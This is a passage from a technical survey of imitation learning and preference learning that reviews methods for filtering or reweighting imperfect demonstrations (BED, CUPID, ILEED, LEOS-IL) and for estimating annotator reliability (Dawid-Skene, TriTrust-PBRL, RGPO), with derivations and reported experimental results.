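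BED was less reliable at rejecting demonstrations with deliberate errors, such as picking up the can efficiently and then throwing it away. These look like skilful, correct demonstrations for most of their length. BED kept 27 of the 104, compared with 15 of 104 failed attempts by lay users.

These tests may also have been too easy. One practised operator supplied most of the good demonstrations in a typical pool, and novices supplied the bad ones, so BED could have done well just by recognising the operator's style. In a home where novices give all the demonstrations, the correct demonstrations would probably vary much more.

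Sojib and Begum also ran BED on the can task without giving it the number of sound demonstrations, and it made at most seven mistakes in a pool of 150. It is hard to see why this worked, because the loss printed in their paper is smallest when every weight is zero.

In the same paper, Sasaki and Yamashina's method never succeeded more than 22% of the time on any of the five tasks, and it did worse than plain cloning on three simulated robots. The comparison seems unfair because Sojib and Begum didn't tune the method's settings and gave it only 25 demonstrations on the simulated robots. If the method split these five ways, as in the original experiments, each network trained on five demonstrations.

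Imperfect demonstrations can be worth keeping. Sojib and Begum cite earlier work in which inefficient but successful demonstrations made the policy more robust. They attribute this to the extra situations those demonstrations covered. Some recent methods therefore try to correct faulty demonstrations or learn from them. *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* repairs them with diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) extrapolates from people's imperfect actions to the behaviour they intended. This preserves more of the data, but a wrong guess about the intended behaviour would add an error that nobody demonstrated.

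### Comparing the pool with trusted data

A small set of trusted demonstrations can help a learner recognise when a minority of the pool is correct. If nearly all the trusted demonstrations turn right where 60% of the pool turns left, the learner has a reason to prefer the 40% that turn right.

Let E(*s*, *a*) be how often a pair of situation and action occurs in good demonstrations, and U(*s*, *a*) how often it occurs in the pool (usually with the trusted data added). The learner would like to maximise Σ E(*s*, *a*) log π(*a* | *s*), but most of its samples follow U. It can correct for this with the weight

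*w*(*s*, *a*) = E(*s*, *a*) / U(*s*, *a*),

because U × *w* = E. In the example, suppose the trusted demonstrations go right 95% of the time. Samples that go right then get a weight of 0.95/0.4, or about 2.4, and those that go left get 0.05/0.6, or about 0.08. With these weights, the pool also goes right 95% of the time.

Estimating E and U separately is difficult when a situation consists of dozens of measurements or a camera image. A classifier can estimate their ratio directly. It outputs a number *c*(*s*, *a*) between 0 and 1, and training makes this number high for trusted samples and low for pool samples by maximising

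Σ E(*s*, *a*) log *c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ U(*s*, *a*) log (1 − *c*(*s*, *a*)).

For any one pair, setting the derivative to zero gives E/*c* = U/(1 − *c*), so the best output is *c* = E/(E + U). Rearranging gives

*c* / (1 − *c*) = E / U,

which is the desired weight. A pair that is four times as common in the trusted data as in the pool should get *c* = 0.8 and hence a weight of 4.

*Imitation Learning from Imperfection* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) compares using this weight with training on the trusted data alone and with pooling all the data at equal weight. In the next table, *n* is the number of trusted demonstrations, *u* the number of other demonstrations, *S* the number of possible situations and *T* the number of steps in a demonstration. The formulas show how the gap between the expert's average reward and the learner's changes with these quantities, ignoring constant factors.

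| Training data | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|
| Trusted only | *S T*² / *n* |
| Everything, equal weight | [*u* / (*n* + *u*)] × (expert's reward − other source's reward) + *S T*² log(*n* + *u*) / (*n* + *u*) |
| Everything, density-ratio weight | *S T*² / (*n* + *u*/μ) |

The second row contains a term that doesn't shrink as the pool grows. If 90% of the data come from a source that earns 40 points less than the expert, this term is 36 points. Li and colleagues also construct a task in which the actual loss is of this order. In the third row, μ is large if the other source rarely does what the expert does, and the extra data then help very little.

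The third bound holds only under further conditions, including that some linear rule on the classifier's features separates expert-like samples from the others. The features must also generalise. If the classifier treats every pair as unrelated to all the others, it gives zero weight to any good action that appears only in the pool, so the extra data contribute nothing. Li and colleagues don't say how to find suitable features, but they report that neural networks can usually learn them.

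The method was tested on four simulated robots, with one trusted demonstration for each. The next table gives average scores, scaled so that a random policy scores 0% and the expert scores 100%.

| Additional data | Trusted only | Equal weight | Density-ratio weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million samples recorded while the expert was learning | 38% | 92% | 94% |
| Ten clean demonstrations and five with random actions | 38% | 35% | 69% |

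The weight hardly mattered when the extra data were mostly good. In the second row, ten clean demonstrations should have greatly helped a learner that had only one, but with equal weights the five corrupted ones more than cancelled out the benefit. On five Atari games with corrupted data, the weighted method scored 36%, compared with 32% for the trusted data alone and 27% for equal weights.

**Judging an action by where it leads.** The density ratio favours actions that resemble the trusted ones. If the trusted set is small, it contains few mistakes and therefore few recoveries, so the classifier is likely to reject recovery moves as well. Yue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning*, addressed this by asking whether an action leads to a situation that experts visit. Their method has four steps:

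1. Train a classifier on situations alone, ignoring actions, to recognise those that are typical of the trusted data.
2. Search the pool for such situations.
3. Select the actions that came shortly before each one, up to a chosen number of steps back.
4. Clone the trusted data together with the selected actions, but use a selected action only in situations that the trusted data don't cover.

The last step matters because an action that eventually leads back to states the expert has visited may still be worse than what the expert would do. When Yue and colleagues removed this restriction, training became unstable.

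The method had the best score on 20 of 21 simulated tasks. In one of them, a four-legged robot had to find its way through a medium-sized maze, and the learner had one trusted demonstration and 1,000 low-quality ones. The method scored 65 out of 100, while density-ratio weighting scored 6. The exception was a task with a hopping robot, where the method scored 69, density-ratio weighting scored 73, and another classifier-based method scored 78.

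Yue and colleagues say the method's main limitation is that the pool and the trusted data must share some situations. If only experts reach the situations that experts visit, the method selects nothing. The method also doesn't check what a demonstrator does on the way to a situation that experts visit. If a driver scrapes a wall and then returns to the right lane, where experts drive, the scrape could end up in the training data.

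### Measuring the effect on the trained policy

The methods so far score a demonstration by its resemblance to something else, or by where its actions lead. A more direct test is whether the learner would perform better without it. This could be measured by retraining the policy once for each omitted demonstration, but that usually takes too much computation. Influence functions instead estimate the effect of omitting a demonstration from a single trained policy.

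Let θ be the policy's parameters and ℓ(*d*) the cloning loss on demonstration *d*. Giving *d* a small extra weight ε moves the parameters by about −ε C⁻¹∇ℓ(*d*), where C is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. If J is the policy's expected reward, it changes at the rate

Influence(*d*) = −∇J · C⁻¹∇ℓ(*d*).

The learner can't compute ∇J directly, because J depends on how the environment responds. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, estimate it by running the trained policy several times and recording the result *R* of each run as 1 for success or −1 for failure. By a standard identity,

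∇J = average over runs of [*R* × Σ ∇ log π(*a* | *s*)],

with the sum running over the steps of the run. The environment's own probabilities drop out because they don't depend on θ.

CUPID combines the two formulas to score each demonstration. For every run, it estimates how much demonstration *d* raised or lowered the log-probability of the actions the policy took. It adds this estimate to the demonstration's score if the run succeeded, subtracts it if the run failed, and divides the total by the number of runs. Suppose there are two runs, and a demonstration raised the log-probability by 3 units in the successful one and by 5 in the failed one. Its score is (3 − 5)/2 = −1, so it is a candidate for removal. CUPID then drops the *k* demonstrations with the lowest scores. It can also rank new demonstrations and add the best.

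The demonstrations in this setting all complete the task, so a filter that removed only failures would keep every one.

**Experiments.** Agia and colleagues used three simulated tasks with 300 demonstrations each and three tasks on a real robot arm with 120 to 160. CUPID could use 100 runs of the policy in simulation and 25 on the real robot. The baselines included:

- random selection
- DemInf, which prefers demonstrations that are varied but have predictable actions
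- Demo-SCORE, which trains a classifier to tell situations in successful runs from those in failed ones
- an oracle with access to the true labels, such as the quality of each demonstration

In the simulated tasks, DemInf selected the demonstrations with the highest human quality ratings when filtering, but the policies trained on CUPID's selection did as well or better. Combining CUPID with a quality measure that penalises erratic demonstrations gave the best results. On a difficult task with two robot arms, this combination beat the published policy while using less than a third of the demonstrations.

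The benefit depended heavily on the task. About 15% of the data was enough for lifting a block, but removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse at fitting a square nut onto a peg.

The real-robot tasks show more clearly what a quality measure can miss. In one, the robot tucked a recycling bin under a shelf. Two thirds of the demonstrations involved sliding the bin, and the rest involved picking it up and moving it. For the test, the researchers changed the weight distribution inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. The policy trained on all the data always slid the bin and failed every time. When CUPID filtered the data or selected additional demonstrations, the policy succeeded in 84% to 88% of runs, about as often as with the oracle.

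DemInf rated the more varied pick-up demonstrations as poor, so its policy still slid the bin. The policy from the combination that had worked best in simulation also slid the bin. Demo-SCORE couldn't run because it needs some successes to learn from. Sasaki and Yamashina's reweighting would probably have made the problem worse, raising the share of sliding demonstrations from 67% to 80% in the second round and 89% in the third.

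In another task, the robot had to pull a book from a shelf, vertically or horizontally depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, each movement tended to occur with a particular background colour, so the policy learned to rely partly on the colour and succeeded in 44% of runs. CUPID raised this to 84% by removing demonstrations that reinforced the false association. In the third task, tying a rope in a figure of eight, CUPID improved the success rate by an average of 38%, and adding the quality measure helped further.

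Agia and colleagues report that intuitive quality measures sometimes produced a worse policy than choosing demonstrations at random. This is a reason for caution about any filter that equates consistency with competence, including BED. However, part of CUPID's advantage comes from data on the policy's failures under the test conditions. DemInf used only the demonstrations, which could not show that sliding had stopped working.

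Scoring a large dataset with CUPID takes about as much computation as training the policy. The scores are noisy when there are few runs, although the ranking settled after 25 to 50 runs on the two easier simulated tasks and 50 to 100 on the hardest. CUPID also scores each demonstration separately, so it can't detect that two demonstrations are redundant or that one is useful only alongside another.

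**Using demonstrations instead of test runs.** Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, measure influence on a small set of validation demonstrations that show the desired behaviour. Let *g*(*s*, *a*) be the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make action *a* more probable in situation *s*, scaled to length 1. The score of a training pair is

score(*s*, *a*) = max *g*(*s*′, *a*′) · *g*(*s*, *a*),

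where the maximum is over all the validation pairs (*s*′, *a*′). A high score means that learning the training pair would also improve the policy's prediction of at least one validation pair. The method averages the scores within each demonstration and keeps the demonstrations with the highest averages. For speed, it leaves out the matrix C.

Lee and colleagues found that adding up the effects on all the validation pairs, as standard influence functions do, gave noisier scores. They reason that a demonstration of picking something up helps little in judging how to turn a screw. They score whole demonstrations because selecting individual pairs yielded many near-identical grasping moments and too few of the movements leading up to them.

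Taking the maximum also hides harm. Suppose a training pair has a similarity of 0.9 with one validation pair and −0.2 with nine others. The sum is −0.9, so the pair probably does more harm than good, but the maximum is 0.9. The method therefore works better when bad demonstrations look unlike anything in the validation set than when they are right in one respect and wrong in many others.

Lee and colleagues tested the new method in simulation on 100 successful and 100 failed attempts to put a can in the right bin, with ten successful attempts for validation. They also tested it on a real robot arm that grasped a banana, moved several objects and opened a cabinet. Two baselines selected data by its similarity to the validation set, one comparing situations and actions and the other comparing movement in the camera images. The new method improved on them by up to 23.2% in simulation and 30.0%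 on the real robot. It had some help in these tests, because it kept as many demonstrations as there were successful ones whenever that number was available. Otherwise it kept half.

### Choosing a method for a given pool

The choice of method depends mainly on what the designer can check. If a robot can safely attempt the task a few dozen times, CUPID is the best supported of these methods and the only one that responds directly to failures under the conditions the robot will face. If failed attempts would be dangerous but an experienced operator can record ten good demonstrations, Quality over Quantity is a better choice.

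The density ratio works well when the pool is a large body of ordinary behaviour with many good samples and the trusted set covers most of the situations that matter. If the trusted set covers only a narrow range, Yue and colleagues' method can make better use of the pool. Both methods depend entirely on the trusted set being sound.

When the unlabelled pool is the only data available, both BED and the reweighting method of Sasaki and Yamashina are reasonable if errors are scattered and there is one main way of doing the task properly. Reweighting needs a lot of data and suits demonstrations that are good apart from brief slips, while BED is better for demonstrations that went wrong as a whole. Neither is suitable when the common practice may itself be wrong.

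The sepsis records from the first section are a hard case. CUPID would require a half-trained policy to treat patients, and filtering by consistency would reinforce any harmful practice that is common. The most promising option would be for specialists to review a sample of records, with the ones they approve used as trusted data. They would have to judge decisions rather than outcomes, and the sample would need to include patients who deteriorated. If the trusted data contained only straightforward cases, the classifier would learn to reject the treatment of difficult ones.

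The designer usually also has to decide how much to reject. Hussein and colleagues' method requires the number of trustworthy demonstrations, BED normally requires the proportion, and CUPID and Quality over Quantity require a number to remove or keep. A guess that is too strict discards sound data, which is harmful on tasks like the square nut. If the policies can be tested, the designer can train them at several levels of filtering, starting with none, and compare the results.

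## Comparing several identified experts with one another

Suppose 60% of the actions recorded in some situation are "left" and 40% are "right". In an anonymous pool, these could come from ten people who each go left 60% of the time, or from six who always go left and four who always go right. If each sample is labelled with the person who supplied it, a learner can tell these cases apart after a few samples from each person. It can measure any steady tendency in the same way, such as how often an expert is correct or whether they habitually pick the worse option, and then use it to interpret the rest of that expert's data.

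Knowing which expert gave each answer doesn't reveal which answers are right, so the learner has to judge each expert by comparison with the others. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each observer's error rates from patient records alone, when nobody can check the records against the truth.

### Accuracy from agreement

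A small example shows how this is possible. Three doctors judge whether each of a long series of scans shows a tumour. Doctor *i* is right with probability *p*ᵢ, whatever the scan shows, and the doctors err independently. Let *e*ᵢ = 2*p*ᵢ − 1, which runs from −1 for a doctor who is always wrong to 1 for one who is always right. Two doctors agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability

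*p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ + (1 − *p*ᵢ)(1 − *p*ⱼ) = (1 + *e*ᵢ*e*ⱼ) / 2.

Suppose doctors 1 and 2 agree on 74% of scans, doctors 1 and 3 on 34%, and doctors 2 and 3 on 38%. Then *e*₁*e*₂ = 0.48, *e*₁*e*₃ = −0.32 and *e*₂*e*₃ = −0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives *e*₁² = 0.64, so *e*₁ is either 0.8 or −0.8. Doctors 1, 2 and 3 are right 90%, 80% and 30% of the time if *e*₁ is 0.8, or 10%, 20% and 70% of the time if it is −0.8.

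Both answers fit the agreement rates perfectly. If the learner assumes that most of the doctors are better than chance, it picks the first answer. It should then reverse doctor 3's judgements, which makes them right 70% of the time. With only two doctors, the learner would have one equation and two unknowns.

Dawid and Skene's model is more general because it gives each observer a table with the probability of every possible answer given every possible truth, so an observer can be good at recognising one condition and poor at another. The EM (expectation-maximisation) algorithm fits the model by alternately estimating the tables from the current probabilities of the possible true answers and updating those probabilities, giving the most weight to the observers whose tables are most informative. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls the model a workhorse of crowdsourcing,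 but notes that the quality of the solution EM finds is hard to characterise.

One table per expert can be too simple. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) analyses a case in which each worker is expert on only one of two types of question. In this case, the error rate of majority voting falls exponentially, while Dawid and Skene's method can achieve only a much slower, polynomial rate. The learner could also estimate each worker's speciality, but this adds another set of unknowns.

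### Demonstrators with different skills

Comparing demonstrators is harder than comparing annotators, because two people may never face the same situation, and there may be several good actions in it. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, address both problems with a method called ILEED. It learns a single policy together with each demonstrator's expertise in each situation:

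ρ(*i*, *s*) = σ(*f*(*s*) · ω(*i*)).

Here *f*(*s*) is a list of numbers for how much situation *s* calls on each of several skills, and ω(*i*) lists how good demonstrator *i* is at each one. The function σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)) turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. If there are *n* possible actions, demonstrator *i* takes action *a* with probability

ρ(*i*, *s*) π(*a* | *s*) + [1 − ρ(*i*, *s*)] / *n*,

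where π is the good policy the learner wants. A demonstrator with full expertise follows π, and one with none picks at random. For continuous actions, low expertise instead widens the spread around the good action. The learner adjusts π, *f* and ω together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. If it set every ρ to 1, this would be ordinary cloning.

This discounts unlikely actions by weak demonstrators. Suppose there are five actions and the current policy gives one of them a probability of 5%. If a demonstrator with ρ = 0.1 takes that action, the model assigns a 97% probability to it having been picked at random, so the policy hardly changes. If the demonstrator has ρ = 0.95, the model assigns an 83% probability to them having followed the good policy, and the action becomes considerably more probable.

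Different combinations of policy and expertise can still explain the same behaviour. Suppose there are two actions, and one demonstrator goes left 80% of the time and another 65%. The good policy might be to go left 80% of the time, with expertise levels of 1 and 0.5, or to go left always, with levels of 0.6 and 0.3. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the learner can find the right policy if it knows *f* and the situations share skills in a way that makes a demonstrator's expertise in some situations constrain their expertise in others. In practice, the learner has to estimate *f* too.

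ILEED beat the methods it was compared with in 21 of 23 settings, by 7% on average. The results included:

- **A grid game with moving obstacles.** Nine of ten simulated demonstrators acted almost entirely at random. ILEED scored 0.91 out of a possible 1, and cloning scored 0.18.
- **A robot arm placing a square nut on a peg.** Six people of varying skill had supplied 300 demonstrations. Over seven subsets of the data, ILEED succeeded 66.4% of the time on average and the best cloning method 61.6%. On the full set they tied at 78%.
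- **Chess endgames.** From the moves alone, ILEED ranked five groups of players in the same order as their real ratings, although its estimates spanned only 0.921 to 0.933.
- **Three grid games in a row.** Each of three demonstrators was expert at one game and acted almost at random in the others. ILEED scored 0.70 and the best demonstrator 0.44.

The last result shows most clearly what a learner can gain from knowing which demonstrator did what, since no single demonstrator was worth copying throughout. It also comes from the only one of these experiments that used expertise levels specific to each situation. In the others, situation-specific levels didn't improve on a single level per demonstrator. Some of ILEED's advantage in the obstacle game must have come from something else, because ILEED also beat cloning by 0.94 to 0.63 when all ten demonstrators were competent.

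ILEED could learn from one competent demonstrator in ten because it models the others' mistakes as random. It cannot represent a demonstrator who makes the same mistake every time. Beliaev and colleagues acknowledge that their model of bad behaviour is simple.

### Telling good behaviour from consistently bad behaviour

*Imitating the Imperfect* drops the assumption that bad actions are random. Its method, LEOS-IL, treats demonstrator *i*'s data as a mixture

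α(*i*) G(*s*, *a*) + [1 − α(*i*)] B(*s*, *a*),

where G describes good behaviour and B bad behaviour, as in the previous section's model of an anonymous pool. B can take any form, but all the demonstrators share the same G and B and differ only in α, the share of their samples that are good.

The method has an offline stage, which uses only the demonstrations, and an online stage, in which the learner practises the task. The offline stage relies on a simple idea. If some demonstrators are better than others, a good action is more likely to have come from one of the better ones, so guessing who supplied an action gives information about its quality. Let *f* be the probability that a pair of situation and action is good, assuming that good and bad pairs are equally common overall. If all the demonstrators supplied equally many pairs, the probability that this one came from demonstrator *i*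 is proportional to

α(*i*) *f* + [1 − α(*i*)](1 − *f*).

For example, one demonstrator might have α = 0.9 and another α = 0.1. If a classifier assigns a 90% probability that a pair came from the first, then *f* = 1, and if it assigns 50%, then *f* = 0.5. If both demonstrators had the same α, the classifier could do no better than chance, and its guesses would not indicate quality.

The learner doesn't know α at the start, so it estimates α and *f* in turn:

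1. Guess each α at random between 0.1 and 0.9.
2. Train a scoring model for *f* so that the formula predicts who supplied each pair.
3. Set each α to the share of that demonstrator's pairs with a score above 0.5.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. If the α values end up nearly equal, start again with new guesses.
5. Ask an expert whether a few of the pairs are good. If most of the scores are the wrong way round, replace *f* with 1 − *f* and every α with 1 − α.

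Step 5 is necessary because this replacement leaves the formula unchanged, so you can't tell from the data which of the two kinds of behaviour is the good one. The main experiments involved asking the expert five questions, but asking one worked about as well.

In the online stage, the learner practises in a simulator and receives the reward −log(1 − *f*) for each action. The scoring model was initially trained only on demonstrations, so its scores for the learner's behaviour may be wrong. The method therefore keeps retraining it, using the learner's behaviour as bad examples and the highest-scoring demonstrations as good ones. Once this set of demonstrations stops changing much, the method freezes the scoring model. Otherwise, as the learner improved, the model would be trained to score nearly perfect behaviour as bad and would start to mislabel the demonstrations too.

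The tests used four simulated robots. For each robot, six demonstrators supplied 5,000 pairs each. The good pairs came from a fully trained controller and the bad ones from an early version of it. In the next table, the oracle is a standard imitation method that received only the good pairs. The other column shows the best of five methods that received the whole dataset, including cloning and ILEED.

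| Robot | Good share per demonstrator | Best other method | Oracle | LEOS-IL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 10–90% | 1,744 | 5,660 | 6,085 |
| HalfCheetah | 10–90% | 4,336 | 9,278 | 8,751 |
| Swimmer | 10–90% | 116 | 294 | 305 |
| Walker2d | 10–90% | 1,187 | 3,703 | 3,959 |
| Ant | 5–15% | 1,473 | 5,542 | 5,932 |
| HalfCheetah | 5–15% | 3,976 | 9,194 | 7,335 |
| Swimmer | 5–15% | 49 | 244 | 195 |
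| Walker2d | 5–15% | 1,140 | 3,533 | 2,962 |

When the demonstrators varied widely, the offline stage estimated their α values almost exactly. When they were all poor, it overestimated their α values. On the Ant, it estimated the worst demonstrator's α at 15% instead of 5%, though it still ranked all six correctly. Between 21% and 57% of the pairs it classified as good were bad. The online stage reduced this share to 12% or less.

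These results are impressive for data that are mostly bad, but the tests suited the method. The demonstrators shared one good policy and one bad one, whereas real people go wrong in different ways and also differ in style. If two equally good drivers take different routes, a classifier can easily tell them apart, and the method could treat the difference in route as a difference in quality.

The experiments also used the true share of good pairs to decide how many demonstrations to treat as good. With the poor demonstrators on the Ant, this share was 10%. Setting it to 20% cut the score from 5,932 to 1,756, while setting it to 5% made almost no difference, so a designer who has to guess the share should choose a low value.

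### One trust parameter per expert

Preference labels make it possible to measure hostility directly, because an expert who always picks the worse of two options is as consistent as one who always picks the better. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, use this in a method called TriTrust-PBRL. (PBRL stands for preference-based reinforcement learning.) The learner trains a reward model *R*, which scores stretches of behaviour, together with a trust parameter α(*k*) for each expert *k*. The probability that expert *k* prefers behaviour *x* to behaviour *y* is

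σ(α(*k*) [*R*(*x*) − *R*(*y*)]).

This is the reliability formula from the first section, with the quality gap replaced by a learned difference in reward. The learner fits *R* and every α by minimising the negative log-likelihood of all the labels with gradient descent.

To see how trust changes, write Δ for the reward difference and let *z* be 1 if the expert preferred *x* and 0 if they preferred *y*. The gradient of the loss with respect to α(*k*) is the sum over that expert's labels of

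[σ(α(*k*)Δ) − *z*] Δ,

and each update moves α(*k*) in the opposite direction. Suppose α(*k*) is 0 and Δ is 2, so that *x* is better according to the current reward model. The predicted probability is then one half.

- A reliable expert prefers *x*, so the gradient is (0.5 − 1) × 2 = −1, and trust rises.
- An adversarial expert prefers *y*, so the gradient is (0.5 − 0) × 2 = 1, and trust falls below zero.
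- A guesser prefers each half the time, so on average the gradient is 0 and trust stays put.

If a guesser's trust has drifted up to 0.5, the predicted probability is 73%. The average gradient is then (0.73 − 0.5) × 2 = 0.46, which pushes trust back down. If trust is negative, the gradient pushes it back up in the same way.

Once trust in an expert is negative, the reward model also trains on the reverse of their labels, so when they prefer *y* to *x*, it learns that *x* is better.

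A few adjustments keep training stable. The learner limits the size of each trust value, then divides all the values by the largest so they lie between −1 and 1. It also gives experts with trust near zero less weight when it updates the reward model. In a test with two reliable experts, two guessers and one adversary, a simulated walking robot scored about 950 with all the adjustments and about 550 without the reduced weight for guessers.

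### The reward and its opposite

The updates move trust in the right direction only if the reward model already ranks behaviour roughly correctly. The labels can't guarantee this, because reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. For example, if *R*(*x*) = 3, *R*(*y*) = 1 and an expert's trust is 1, the probability that they prefer *x* is σ(1 × 2), or 88%. If *R*(*x*) = −3, *R*(*y*) = −1 and the trust is −1, the reward difference is −2 and the probability is σ(−1 × −2), also 88%.

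The same is true of every pair and every expert, so no number of labels can show which version is right. The choice doesn't matter for predicting labels, but a policy trained on the reversed reward will learn the worst behaviour it can find.

Hosseini and colleagues prove that this is nearly the only ambiguity if the comparisons link all the behaviours and the experts share enough comparisons. The labels then determine the trust values up to a common sign, and the reward up to the same sign and an added constant. Their experiments don't meet these conditions, because no two experts judged the same pair. The experts are linked only because one reward model has to fit all their labels, which works to the extent that what the model learns from one expert's pairs carries over to another's.

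TriTrust chooses the sign by majority. The reward model starts at zero for all behaviour and every expert starts with equal trust, so the first update treats all labels alike and moves the reward in the direction most of the informative experts favour. Trust then rises for experts who agree with it and falls for those who oppose it. The team tested this on artificial data with four experts, training 200 times for each mixture. The table shows how often the learned reward had the right orientation.

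| Experts | Reward starts at zero | Large random start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 guessing | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 adversarial | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 adversarial | 0% | 62.5% |

Hosseini and colleagues attribute the poor results in the last column to a large random reward pointing in an arbitrary direction. That alone would give the right orientation about half the time, not 18%. The trust updates probably overshoot as well. A random reward makes every expert look like a guesser, so the first updates push trust in every expert down towards zero, and dividing by the tiny starting values makes them about 100 times larger. If trust in every expert ends up negative, the learner adopts the opposite of what most experts said. This would also explain why the random start did better when most of the experts were adversarial.

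A moderate random start is much less risky. When the starting differences in reward were about as large as an ordinary neural network would produce, the orientation was still right at least 92% of the time in mixtures where reliable experts outnumbered adversarial ones.

The team then tried all 66 mixtures of ten experts. Starting from zero, the learner got the orientation right about 99% of the time when reliable experts outnumbered adversarial ones. At a tie it did about as well as chance, and with more adversaries it learned the reversed reward. Guessers mattered little, so the "reliable majority" that the method needs only has to outnumber the adversaries, not make up more than half of the group.

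An adversary who lies only some of the time is harder to exploit. With three reliable experts and a fourth who reversed half of their answers, trust in the fourth settled near zero. It was slightly positive when the fourth expert reversed only a quarter of their answers. These values are sensible averages, but a single number can't separate the expert's honest answers from the false ones.

### Why a liar can be worth more than a guesser

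Hosseini and colleagues also used the method to train policies for simulated robots, building it into PEBBLE, an existing system that treats all labels equally. In this kind of training, the experts judge behaviour the learner produces as it trains, so an early error in the reward also affects which behaviour they judge later.

On the Sweep-Into task, a robot arm has to sweep an object into a hole. Three experts were reliable and one was adversarial. TriTrust succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for a learner trained on the true reward. RIME, which looks for individual labels that are likely to be wrong, succeeded about half as often as TriTrust. PEBBLE and MCP, a method designed to withstand corrupted labels, almost never succeeded. When a guesser replaced the adversary, every method learned the task and the gaps were smaller.

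RIME and MCP judge labels one at a time, and they weren't designed for an expert who is always wrong. A fairer comparison is with a version of Dawid and Skene's model in which each expert has a fixed probability of reporting the opposite of what the reward model predicts. On the walking task described earlier, this version reached about 850 before dropping to roughly 700 near the end, while TriTrust stayed at about 950. So signed trust seems to help, though by much less than the comparison with PEBBLE suggests.

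With two reliable experts and three guessers, TriTrust scored 263 on the walking task, Walker-Walk, after 500 comparisons. Surprisingly, it scored higher, at 533, when an adversary replaced one of the guessers.

A learner can get more information from a consistent liar than from a guesser, because the liar has to know the right answer to avoid it. For a choice between two equally likely options, an expert who is right 90% of the time provides 0.53 bits of information, and so does one who is right 10% of the time, provided the learner knows which is which, while a guesser provides none. If five experts share 500 comparisons equally, two reliable experts and three guessers supply 200 informative labels. Replacing one guesser with a liar raises the number to 300.

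This example was the most favourable of the four pairs of mixtures that Hosseini and colleagues compared. The adversary helped in three of the four. The average gain was 98 points at 500 comparisons and 36 at 1,000, and it disappeared by 3,000. Each score came from only five training runs. The advantage also depends on the learner identifying the adversary correctly. A learner that trusts everyone equally would do much better with the guesser.

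### Reliability of language-model annotators

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies Dawid and Skene's model almost unchanged to preference labels for language models. Its method, RGPO, assumes that each pair of answers has a true verdict: the first is better, the second is better, or they tie. Each annotator has a three-by-three table with the probability of each label given each true verdict. EM estimates the tables and the verdicts together, and RGPO discards pairs whose most probable verdict is a tie.

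An annotator's reliability is the average probability that they report the true verdict. RGPO uses it to weight the votes on each pair, then measures how one-sided the weighted vote is. If *H* is the entropy of the vote in bits, the pair gets the training weight

[tanh((1 − *H*) / λ) + 1] / 2,

where λ controls how sharply the weight depends on agreement. With λ = 1, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88 and one that splits three to two between equally reliable annotators gets 0.51. The adjustment is fairly mild, since a nearly even split still counts for more than half as much as unanimity.

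RGPO is inconsistent in how it handles an annotator who reverses every label. The table can represent this person, so the first step uses their labels in reverse. But reliability can't be negative, so the second step still counts their vote, with a low weight, for the answer they named.

The team trained two small open models from 2024, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on two datasets. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, whose reliability averaged 0.65. HelpSteer2 has 11,824 comparisons. RGPO classified more pairs as ties than simple vote-counting did, 29% compared with 12% on MultiPref and 32% compared with 12% on HelpSteer2.

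The next table gives Llama's results on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. Each score is how often a judge preferred the model's answers to those of an early version of GPT-4. DPO, SimPO and IPO are ways of training a model directly on preference pairs. Llama scored 36.9% before this training.

| Dataset | Training method | Vote-counting | RGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | DPO | 43.7% | 46.6% |
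| MultiPref | SimPO | 36.1% | 37.6% |
| MultiPref | IPO | 51.9% | 53.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | DPO | 35.0% | 36.7% |
| HelpSteer2 | SimPO | 6.1% | 26.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | IPO | 40.0% | 41.8% |

RGPO improved 32 of 36 scores across both models and all the benchmarks, and 15 of those improvements were statistically significant. Most of the gains were a few points. The largest gain in the table was for a training method that had failed badly on HelpSteer2, and even with RGPO that method left the model worse than before training.

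Huang and colleagues tested whether dropping doubtful pairs would work as well by removing the MultiPref pairs that annotators said they were least confident about. DPO trained on the remaining pairs scored 45.2% on Arena-Hard, about halfway between plain DPO and RGPO. So filtering gives some of the benefit, but estimating reliability seems to add more.

The HelpSteer2 results provide weaker evidence about comparing annotators, because the dataset doesn't record who they were. Huang and colleagues treated everyone whose label came first in the list as one annotator, everyone whose label came second as another, and so on. The six resulting "annotators" had different scoring habits, but if each is a mixture of people, the method can't measure any individual's reliability. The gains on this dataset could come mainly from removing ties and giving less weight to divided votes.

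### What these comparisons take for granted

All these methods assume the experts share one goal. They fit a single policy, reward or true answer, so an expert who has a different goal looks incompetent or hostile. Hosseini and colleagues warn that inverting such an expert's labels could override a legitimate minority view.

These methods also need a way to choose between a solution and its mirror image. Dawid and Skene's model and TriTrust normally do this by assuming that reliable experts outnumber adversarial ones. A few trusted answers can replace that assumption, as in LEOS-IL. Suppose that a correctly oriented reward model would agree with 90% of trusted comparisons. If the designer checks five and goes with the majority, the chance of choosing the wrong orientation is less than 1%. This check seems worth doing for TriTrust even if most experts are probably reliable. It should come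 early in training, before a reversed reward has shaped much of the behaviour that the experts will judge.

TriTrust also assumes that an expert's tendencies persist, because it gives each expert one number for all situations and times. That number is meaningful only if the expert has provided enough labels. In Huang and colleagues' data, most of the annotators who seemed least reliable had labelled very few pairs.

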